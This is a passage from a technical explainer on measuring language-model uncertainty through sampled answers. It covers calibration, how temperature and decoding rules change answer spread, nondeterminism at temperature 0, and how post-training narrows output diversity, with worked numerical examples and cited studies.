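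The same shift can improve calibration in a model that starts out overconfident. When Ding's participants told GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step on GPQA, its most common answer was right 58% of the time, up from 52%, while the average share of samples giving that answer barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.79. The calibration error fell from 0.30 to 0.22. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares models that answer questions about images with and without reasoning, and reports better calibration with reasoning in all 16 comparisons. In one comparison, a small Gemma model's error on mathematics questions fell from 0.52 to 0.27.

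These results are compatible with those for base models. If reasoning raises accuracy more than it raises agreement between sampled answers, it would make an overconfident assistant better calibrated but a well-calibrated base model underconfident. Whether reasoning helps or harms calibration would therefore depend on how well calibrated the model was without it.

But reasoning can also make the remaining errors harder to notice. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning switched on or off, so that both conditions had exactly the same weights. The study drew eight samples per question at temperature 0.6 from five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Its main measure is the probability that two wrong samples for the same question give the same answer. If a question has n wrong samples,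 and nₐ of them give answer a, this is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

If three of four wrong samples are the same, C is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3) = 0.5. If all four differ, C is 0.

Reasoning raised the average of this measure in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger. A reasoning model might make mistakes only on the hardest questions, where errors might coincide anyway, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both conditions. Reasoning still concentrated the errors in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

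Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Althoubi did not measure calibration, and overall calibration could improve even if samples agree more on the remaining errors. Someone who relies on disagreement to catch mistakes would then face fewer mistakes but miss a larger proportion of them.

### Training can change what agreement means

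Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not encourage a model to vary its wrong ones, because a wrong answer gets zero reward whether or not other attempts make the same mistake. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, argue that such training harms calibration, but their measurements show little overall change. Averaged over four sets of questions, calibration error went from 0.173 to 0.186 for a Llama model, from 0.201 to 0.206 for a Mistral model and from 0.259 to 0.258 for a Qwen model.

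The researchers then added a second reward that favours right answers that agree with the model's other attempts and wrong answers that disagree with them. The average error fell to 0.108 for Llama, 0.130 for Mistral and 0.111 for Qwen, with little or no loss of accuracy on most of the question sets. Part of the gain carried over to questions unlike those in the training set. This training made agreement among each model's answers better evidence of correctness.

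Their figures are not directly comparable with the others in this section because they define confidence as exp(−H), where H is semantic entropy. For three answers with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, that gives a confidence of 0.45. If the top answer in such cases were right 70% of the time, the model would be perfectly calibrated by its top share but underconfident by 25 points by exp(−H).

Asking an assistant to judge its answer, instead of counting samples, introduces a different bias. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked assistants how likely a proposed answer to a question was to be right, presenting the same answer either as the assistant's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion. On average, the assistants were 16, 18 or 27 points more confident when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The gap varied widely between models. When models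 gave their confidence as a percentage, it was under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B. The answers were identical, so the extra confidence had nothing to do with whether they were right. Answer shares avoid this bias because they don't require the model to judge its answer.

### Why a calibrated base model makes errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and his colleagues argue that a calibrated base model will inevitably make errors like these, even if its training text contains none.

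Take a person whose birthday is missing from the training text, and suppose that people who write about birthdays always give a date. A model with no other information does best to spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, and it will be wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove a general inequality that covers this case:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / erroneous statements) − δ

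The misclassification rate is how often the model is wrong when used to sort valid statements from erroneous ones. A statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of erroneous statements, here 1/364. Half of the test cases are valid statements and half are random errors. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, so no date passes, and the classifier is wrong about the valid half, for a misclassification rate of 1/2. With one valid date and 364 erroneous ones, the error rate must be at least 1 − 0.003 − δ.

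The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass and their total probability in real text. In the birthday example no statement passes, so δ is 0 and the inequality gives 99.7%, the same as the direct calculation.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small in base models for much the same reason Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibrated answers. If δ were large, scaling the probability of all the statements above the threshold up or down would lower the loss, so training should already have made that change. But δ is a weaker test of calibration than the expected calibration error because it uses only one threshold. It also compares the model with the text, while the calibration of sampled answers compares an answer's share of the samples with how often such answers are right.

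A model can avoid the birthday error by always writing "I don't know". It gives that response a probability of 1, which is above the threshold, but the text in this example never contains it, so δ is 1 and the inequality no longer forces any errors. A model that always gives the same wrong date also has a δ of 1. It makes as many errors as the calibrated model but shows no variation, whereas the calibrated model's guesses have an entropy of ln 365 (5.90 nats). Repeated sampling can therefore easily detect the errors that calibration forces on a base model in this example.

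For a class of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, the unavoidable error rate depends on the share of them that occur only once in the training text. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen exactly once to estimate the probability of seeing something new. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, a calibrated base model should be wrong about birthdays roughly 20% of the time. The exact theorem subtracts terms that shrink as the training text grows, so with a hundred million examples and δ equal to 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%.

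The result does not make errors inevitable in assistants. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer the questions covered by a database and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. They argue that models keep guessing after post-training largely because of tests that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

### What a calibrated 50% can mean

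A model can be well calibrated on a whole set of questions but badly calibrated on parts of it. The program that labelled comments with a constant confidence of 0.7 was calibrated overall, although it was right on 90% of one half and 50% of the other. If a model had the same confidence and was right on 90% of mathematics questions and 50% of an equal number of history questions, it would be overconfident by 20 points on history. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be calibrated on separate subjects as long as they can distinguish them, because a rule for adjusting confidence could then treat each subject differently. This expectation does not cover differences that a model cannot detect.

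Even within one subject, a calibrated share describes how often answers are right across a group of questions, and cannot establish whether the answer to any one question is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined how often a small Qwen model repeated right and wrong answers to mathematics problems. Very common answers were usually right and rare ones usually wrong, but right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in the middle range.

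Calibration also assumes that each question has one right answer. If a model is asked to name one component of the fire triangle and answers "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" equally often, it is right every time. But each answer makes up only about 33% of the samples, so the usual calculation counts the model as underconfident by about 67 percentage points.

The calculation also doesn't separate the world's uncertainty from the model's. Suppose someone tosses a thousand fair coins out of sight and asks a model how each one landed, then asks it a thousand questions about Swahili words, each with two possible meanings. The model's sampled answers split about evenly on every question. In both sets, the more frequent answer is right about half the time, so the model is calibrated at 50%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the standard measures do not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty.

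If the model learns Swahili, it will give the right meaning in every sample. Its average gap from the dictionary falls from 0.69 nats to 0, but its calibration error is close to 0 both before and after. A researcher needs more than one correct answer per question to tell the coin questions from the Swahili ones. For example, a second toss of each coin would often differ from the first, while a second look in the dictionary would give the same meaning.

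## How temperature and other decoding choices change the measurement

The spread of a model's answers depends partly on decoding, the procedure that turns token probabilities into text. The best-known decoding setting is temperature, a number T that divides every token's score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Sampling at temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model answers a question with one token, and at temperature 1 it gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. At temperature 0.5, squaring these gives 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 0.845 and 0.155. At temperature 2, taking square roots and rescaling gives about 0.60 and 0.40.

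The entropy of the sampled answers is 0.43 nats at temperature 0.5, 0.61 at 1 and 0.67 at 2, although neither the world nor the model's knowledge has changed. A system that abstains when entropy exceeds 0.5 nats would therefore answer at temperature 0.5 and refuse at 1 and 2.

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) note in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* that at temperature 0 the most probable token gets all the probability, which amounts to greedy decoding. At very high temperatures, every token in the vocabulary becomes almost equally likely and the output turns to nonsense. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) write in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* that choosing a temperature "effectively means that a different language model is used".

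### Why temperature 1 suits base models

Temperature 1 leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, so a base model that has learned the frequencies of its training text reproduces those frequencies only at that temperature.

Training could easily change a model's effective temperature by multiplying all its scores by a constant. If a base model predicted text better at a temperature of 0.8 than at 1, scaling up its scores slightly would lower its loss. So on text like its training text, the best temperature should be close to 1. This is a simpler case of Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that training makes every easy improvement.

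The argument is weaker for post-trained models, whose later training often uses other losses. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) reports temperatures fitted to three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These temperatures ranged from 1.00 to 2.41 and were mostly above 1, which suggests that the models' probabilities were usually too sharp for the questions asked.

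### Sharpening tokens and sharpening answers

Temperature acts on each token in turn, so its effect on whole answers depends on how they are worded. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model asked for the capital of Australia responds "Sydney" 40% of the time, "Canberra" 30% and "It is Canberra" 30%, so 60% of its responses name Canberra. Temperature 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which lowers Canberra's share to 0.18/0.34, or 53%. Greedy decoding always produces "Sydney", because that is the most likely first token.

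Suppose a second model also names Canberra 60% of the time, but words it as "It is Canberra" or "It's Canberra". Its first token is "It" with probability 0.6 and "Sydney" with probability 0.4, so lowering the temperature raises Canberra's probability by the same amount as rescaling the two answers directly.

| Temperature | Canberra's share, first model | Canberra's share, second model |
|---|---|---|
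| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 69% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 63% | 55% |

In the first model, semantic entropy falls slightly as the temperature rises, from 0.69 nats at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.66 nats at a temperature of 2. Choosing tokens more randomly can therefore make the answers vary less in meaning.

*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric for comparing uncertainty scores. It counts the questions on which a score rises at every step as the temperature goes from 0.3 to 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, semantic entropy did so on only about 4% of TriviaQA questions, which the paper treats as a weakness. But if a model gives the same answer in every sample at all four temperatures, its semantic entropy should stay at zero, and the metric counts that question against the score.

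The wording also matters when the answer shown to the user is generated at a different temperature from the samples. Farquhar and colleagues measure entropy at temperature 1 but grade a separate answer drawn at 0.1. At 0.1, the first model in the example would output Sydney about 90% of the time, although most of its samples at temperature 1 are Canberra. Lamb and colleagues instead take the final answer from the group of samples with the highest confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a fitted temperature, semantic entropy's AUROC on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, was 0.780 with this method and 0.707 with a separate greedy answer. On TriviaQA, the gain was smaller, from 0.849 to 0.853. Part of the gain may arise because grading different answers changes which questions count as errors.

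In long responses, one unlikely token can change the rest of the text. Wu and colleagues sampled Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, but calculated the entropy of the next token from the probabilities before temperature scaling. This entropy still rose with the sampling temperature, because higher temperatures produced more unlikely tokens, and the model's predictions were more spread out in the text that followed.

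### Rules that discard unlikely tokens

Many programs also remove unlikely tokens before each draw and rescale the probabilities of the rest. There are three common rules:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability.

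Suppose five one-token answers have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02.

| Rule | Answers kept | Shares after rescaling | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.06, 0.02 | 1.21 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 4 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.12, 0.06 | 1.13 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 3 | 0.54, 0.33, 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 2 | 0.63, 0.38 | 0.66 |

An answer with a probability of 0.02 will probably be missing from ten samples but will almost certainly appear in a thousand. If a decoding rule has removed the answer, it will not appear in any number of samples, and the KL divergence from any reference distribution that includes it is infinite.

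Herbold and Lemmerich point out that the share of probability top-k keeps varies from one draw to the next. When a single token has 99% of the probability, top-k keeps at least that much. But if all 199,997 tokens in OpenAI's tokeniser were equally likely, a k of 50 would keep only 0.025%. Top-p guarantees a minimum share at each draw, but the losses can compound over a response. With p set to 0.9, the responses still possible after 20 tokens may have had as little as 12% of the original probability.

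These rules can also make the entropy of the samples change suddenly. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.92 and B a probability of 0.08, and the program applies the temperature first and then top-p with p set to 0.9. At temperatures 1 and 1.1, A alone passes 0.9, so every sample is A and the entropy is zero. At 1.2, A's probability falls to 0.88, the rule keeps both tokens, and B appears in about 12% of samples. Someone who saw only the samples at temperature 1 could not tell this model from one that gave B zero probability.

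### Which temperature best reveals errors

Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted errors on TriviaQA best at temperature 0.5. They explain this as a compromise, because raising the temperature made the samples cover more of the possible meanings but also made them less accurate. The loss of accuracy may matter less for newer models, since Wu and colleagues found that the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B hardly changed with temperature on five sets of reasoning problems.

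Song and colleagues found that higher settings worked better for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose at each step on both TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Temperature | TriviaQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.4 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The figures have standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.06, so the small step from 0.7 to 1.0 could be chance, but the overall rise is much larger. The model's stated confidence showed no such improvement, and its AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.70 to 0.58.

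The choice of temperature can affect which method looks best. In their main comparison, Song and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.579 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA, well below the 0.788 for their own method. Semantic entropy has the same AUROC at temperature 0.3, its lowest score across the four temperatures tested.

In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) tested four models on trivia, search queries, biology and arithmetic, and found that no single temperature worked best for every model and task. For Falcon-40B, a base model, the best temperature was 0.6 on TriviaQA but 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. For the post-trained Falcon-7B-Instruct, the best temperature on TriviaQA was 1.0, the highest they tried.

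Their remedy is to draw each of five samples at a different temperature, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 1.0. Across all the models, data sets and uncertainty scores, this fell short of the best fixed temperature by an average of 3.8%. A single temperature chosen for its average performance elsewhere fell short by 5.3%, and one chosen at random by 5.9%. The method is useful when there are no labelled questions to tune with. But the five samples come from five different distributions, so the share of samples giving each answer estimates an average of those distributions, not the model's answer distribution at any one temperature.

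Lamb and colleagues fit the temperature to data instead. They took about 60,000 questions with known answers from each data set and adjusted a single temperature to make the right answers more probable. One version of the procedure also rewarded spread-out probabilities wherever the model's top token was wrong. They used 2,000 further questions to choose between versions and another 2,000 to test the result.

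For Qwen, the fitted temperature raised the AUROC of semantic entropy above the better of two fixed settings, 0.5 and 1.0, on all three data sets. The AUROC rose from 0.834 to 0.853 on TriviaQA, from 0.749 to 0.769 on a set of Google queries, and from 0.666 to 0.780 on SQuAD. A more complex method that chose a separate temperature for each token usually did worse, which Lamb and colleagues attribute to its adapting to filler words that do not affect the answer's meaning. However, fitting needs labelled questions from each new task. Qwen's fitted temperature for sample shares was 1.80 on TriviaQA and 2.41 on the Google queries.

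Arithmetic explains part of why the best setting varies. Suppose a model splits its answers 95–5 on one question and 70–30 on another, and each answer is a single token. Temperature divides the log odds of both splits by the same number, so the second split is more even at every temperature above 0. With unlimited samples, entropy would always rank the second question as more uncertain.

Ten samples are often too few to rank the two questions correctly. At temperature 0.25, all ten samples agree on the second question 72% of the time, so it usually ties with the first. At high temperatures, both splits approach 50–50 and the order depends increasingly on chance. If a tie counts as half a success, the chance of ranking the two questions correctly is 0.64 at temperature 0.25, 0.90 at 0.5, 0.94 at 1 and 0.83 at 2.

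If a model's scores were twice as large, it would give the same results at twice the temperature. Models with sharper probabilities should therefore need higher temperatures. This fits the examples above, in which the base models OPT and Falcon-40B did best at 0.6 or below and several post-trained models did best at 1 or above. However, the studies used different methods and temperature ranges, and none tested the leading models of late 2026.

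### A good ranking can come from a wrong distribution

A temperature can give a high AUROC even when the shares of sampled answers don't match any real-world distribution. For the model that splits 70–30 between A and B, the best temperature depends on the reference distribution. The table gives the KL divergence, in nats, for four possible references.

| Temperature | Only A is right | Only B is right | A and B should split 70–30 | A and B should split 50–50 |
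|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Suppose a model gives answer A more often than answer B. If only A is right, the best temperature is 0. If only B is right, or if the two should be equally common, a higher temperature is always better. A single temperature tuned to rank errors across thousands of questions therefore cannot suit every case. Changing the temperature also cannot make B more common than A, or restore answers to which the model gives almost no probability.

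The best temperature for ranking can also differ from the best one for calibration. On TriviaQA and the Google queries, Lamb and colleagues' fitted temperatures usually improved both ranking and calibration. On SQuAD, where Qwen answered 94% of questions correctly, the fitted temperature raised the AUROC of its sample shares from 0.618 at the better fixed setting to 0.726, but its calibration error also rose slightly, from 0.050 to 0.058. Mistral's calibration error on SQuAD rose from 0.060 to 0.104.

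### Counting error

Sampling error can be as large as the effect of temperature. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time at temperature 1, the standard error of the measured share is 14.5 percentage points with ten samples and 4.6 with a hundred. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the true share to 84.5%, which is also a change of 14.5 points, so ten samples are too few to show reliably which of the two settings produced them. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,100 samples.

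Small samples also make entropy estimates too low on average. For a 70–30 split, the true entropy is 0.61 nats, but the average estimate from ten samples is 0.56. Averaging over many questions reduces random error but not this bias. The bias is larger when a question has many rare answers, because a small sample misses most of them.

Ranking needs fewer samples than calibration. Lamb and colleagues varied the number of samples per question from 5 to 25 for a Llama model. With more samples, the AUROC barely changed but calibration improved, although the gains began to level off after about ten. A system that only has to flag its least certain answers can therefore use fewer samples than a researcher who wants to know what share of a population would choose each answer.

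### Variation at temperature 0

Greedy decoding should give the same response every time, but commercial services often return different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0. This happens because computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

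In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that one user's scores depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service (quoted in Willison, 2025). Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with demand. The batch size can change how the program groups its additions, which slightly changes the scores. A common explanation for the variation is that a graphics chip runs many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. The company argued that this is not the main cause, because a typical run of a language model contains no step that depends on that order.

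Such small differences matter only where two tokens are almost tied. Probabilities of 0.5001 and 0.4999 might swap places, but 0.7 and 0.3 will not. Once one token differs, the rest of the response can change too. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, and no variation when the calculations did not depend on batch size. Many of the 80 outputs may have had the same meaning.

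Variation at temperature 0 is a poor measure of either kind of uncertainty. A model that splits 70–30 between two one-token answers gives the same answer every time, while a model that is almost evenly split between two synonyms may often switch between them.

Operators can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding Thinking Machines Lab's method to SGLang, a program for running language models. The average slowdown was 34%, compared with the 61.5% the Lab had reported. SGLang also lets users set a random seed for each request, so a researcher can reproduce a sample at temperatures above 0 and still use different seeds to measure how much the answers vary.

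## How post-training narrows the range of answers

Temperature rescales a trained model's probabilities, and a user who controls it can undo this by setting it to 1. Post-training changes the probabilities themselves. It usually starts with imitation, which trains the model on chosen answers with the same loss used to train a base model. Many developers then add preference learning, which uses comparisons between answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

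### How reward sharpens a distribution

Developers call the score of a response its reward. A model that maximised its average reward and nothing else would end up giving all its probability to the highest-scoring response. Training therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of response y, π(y) is the trained model's, r(y) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL term and collecting the logarithms turns this into

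β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*), where π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities π\* add up to 1, and training cannot change it. The expression is therefore largest when the KL term is zero, which happens when π equals π\*. So ideal training would give each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.39, raising them from 1.5 to 11.1. The model then answers A about 92% of the time and B 8%, and the entropy of its answers falls from 0.67 nats to 0.29.

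This calculation doesn't depend on whether A is true. The samples would be the same whether the reward came from someone who looked the answer up or from someone who liked its tone. The gap between the model and the truth falls from 0.51 nats to 0.09 if A is the only right answer, but grows from 0.92 to 2.49 if B is. Reward can also make answers more varied. If B's reward were higher by 0.2 instead, the split would be almost exactly even.

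Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. In the example, the evidence favours A by 7.39 to 1, but it bears on whether A is correct only to the extent that correct answers earn higher rewards.

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the variety of the starting model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same formula to argue that under common settings the correct solution is a narrow distribution. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-reward response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The penalty preserves variety when β is large compared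 with the differences in reward, so the disagreement is mostly about which settings developers use. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and describes the penalty as only counteracting this effect.

When two responses earn the same reward, the formula leaves their relative odds unchanged. Suppose a model asked for one component of the fire triangle answers "heat" 50% of the time, "fuel" 30% and "carbon" 20%, and every right answer earns the same reward. Strong training removes the wrong answer, "carbon", and leaves "heat" at 62.5% and "fuel" at 37.5%. The entropy falls from 1.03 nats to 0.66 only because the model stops giving the wrong answer.

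As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards so that every response above a quality threshold ends up equally probable. The answers would then vary more, but how much more would depend on where the developer set the threshold.

The formula describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach. It also covers DPO, but not training by imitation. DPO aims at the same solution by fitting the model directly to comparisons between answers.

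### Raters who prefer typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of the narrowing to the people who compare answers. They argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, and they model the reward as

r(y) = true quality(y) + α ln π₀(y)

The last term is larger for text that the base model finds more probable, and α measures how much raters favour such text. Putting this reward into the formula for π\* gives

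π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality(y)/β)

If several responses are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so their relative odds depend only on the power of π₀. The bias acts like a temperature of 1/(1 + α/β), applied to whole responses instead of tokens. If α equals β, that temperature is 0.5, and a 60–40 split becomes 69–31. If α is five times β, the split becomes 92–8. This is the same split as in the reward example, although here the two answers are equally good.

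Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the one that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence of how much that preference sharpens a model. The estimates use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. Typical text may also be clearer, in which case part of the preference would reflect real quality.

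The bias matters most where many answers are equally good. In an example from the paper, five requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same joke.

### Requests for random answers

Researchers can measure the narrowing exactly by asking a model to sample from a distribution they specify. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of 200 requests at temperature 1. When the range was 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of requests. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of requests. Five other assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also returned particular numbers unusually often (1, 42, 47, 53 and 73).

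When instructed to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 runs. When the percentages were swapped, it answered B every time. So the instruction affected which answer the model gave but did not produce the requested frequencies.

OpenAI's interface does not allow a temperature high enough to fix this. For the 70–30 request, the model's score for A was 14.75 higher than its score for B. Dividing that difference by the temperature would have to give ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to produce a 70–30 split, which requires a temperature of about 17. The maximum is 2, at which B would still appear less than once in a thousand samples. Without the instruction to randomise, the difference was only 6.50, so asking for a mixture made the model more one-sided.

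The same model could describe the distributions it failed to sample from. Over five requested distributions, its samples had an average total variation distance of 0.52 from the target, while the probabilities it wrote out in a single response were within 0.03. The prompt contained the target, so writing it out required little more than reading the prompt. But Jang and colleagues found a similar difference on opinion surveys, where the prompt gives no target.

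They then compared base models with assistants built from them. The table gives the distance from three of the five targets and the average over all five.

| Requested distribution | Llama 3.1 8B: base, assistant | Mistral 7B: base, assistant | Qwen2.5 7B: base, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 0.15, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.30 | 0.08, 0.30 |
| 40–10–0–10–40 | 0.33, 0.35 | 0.37, 0.73 | 0.30, 0.60 |
| 50–20–10–10–10 | 0.30, 0.45 | 0.32, 0.49 | 0.36, 0.50 |
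| Average of all five | 0.19, 0.34 | 0.20, 0.45 | 0.20, 0.54 |

The base models are poor samplers too. In 200 draws, a perfect sampler would average a distance of about 0.05 from the last of these targets, so distances of 0.30 or more are far too large to be due to chance. Post-training made the average worse in every family, but it nearly eliminated the Llama model's error on the 70–30 request.

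The developer of OLMo-2, an open model family, released a copy after each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after imitation, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures do not show what DPO or reinforcement learning would have done alone.

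More training alone does not cause the damage. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model trained further on trillions of tokens without instructions. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and far better than the assistant's 0.540.

The prompt's format is another possible cause, since assistants expect a conversation layout that base models do not. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) attributes a loss of diversity to these layouts. Jang and colleagues tested this by giving every model the same prompt in the base model's format and changing only the weights. They added different amounts of the difference between the post-trained and base weights to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.291 with half, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125%. Most of the increase therefore comes from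 the weights. The conversation format may explain part of the gap between 0.459 and the 0.540 measured with that format, but for OLMo-2 after imitation, the distances with and without it were almost the same.

### Three training paths from one base model

Imitation data also affect how much variety a model loses and when. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied three sets of models built from the same Olmo 3 base model, which has 7 billion parameters:

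- Think models imitated about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct models started from the Think model after its imitation stage and imitated about 2.2 million answers from a wider range of sources, followed by the same two later stages.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming and stories. They used numerical representations of the text to measure how much pairs of responses differed in meaning. The table gives the average share of the base model's variety that remained.

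| After this stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38% | 62% | — |
| DPO | 34% | 39% | — |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety by imitating two sources. Training the Instruct model to imitate more sources then brought some of it back, from 38% to 62%. But DPO removed much of that gain, and both paths ended at about the same level. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data influence when the loss happens more than its final size. This is a reasonable reading, but two paths from one base model are not enough to establish a firm rule.

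Making the Think models answer without reasoning first reduced their accuracy but did not restore the variety in their answers. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of their variety but were much less reliable. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model and 80% for the final Instruct model.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To estimate how much, the researchers measured variety again among correct responses only. On mathematics, between 57% and 64% of the loss remained, so the rest came from having fewer wrong answers. Less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems, and 83% remained on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. A programming assistant's answers may therefore vary less mostly because fewer of them are wrong, whereas on the instruction task most of the lost variety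 was among correct answers.

### Larger assistants can be less varied

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues asked models to continue "Once upon a time" and had another model label each story's genre, location, main character and five other features. They measured variety by the entropy of the labels. In both the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), stories became more varied with model size among base models but less varied among assistants. Asking for several different stories in one conversation increased the variety, and for Llama it removed the decline with size, but the assistants' stories remained less varied than the base models'. The paper credits an earlier benchmark, NoveltyBench, with first reporting the decline.

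Their explanation is that a larger model fits the imitation data more closely, and that data covers a narrower range of content than the base model's training text. In their experiments, models that predicted the imitation data better told less varied stories, as did models trained on more of it. Training on the same data repeatedly may have a similar effect. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that entropy on a set of 40 problems fell from 0.227 nats after one pass through the imitation data to 0.120 after 5.8 passes, before any reinforcement learning.

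To test a remedy based on this explanation, Springer and colleagues trained a model to write a short outline of a text's topic and content before writing the text, and stopped imitation from changing how it chose outlines. On the story task, a 2.5-billion-parameter version recovered about 85% of the variety that ordinary imitation had removed. This supports their view that imitation mainly narrows the choice of what to write about.

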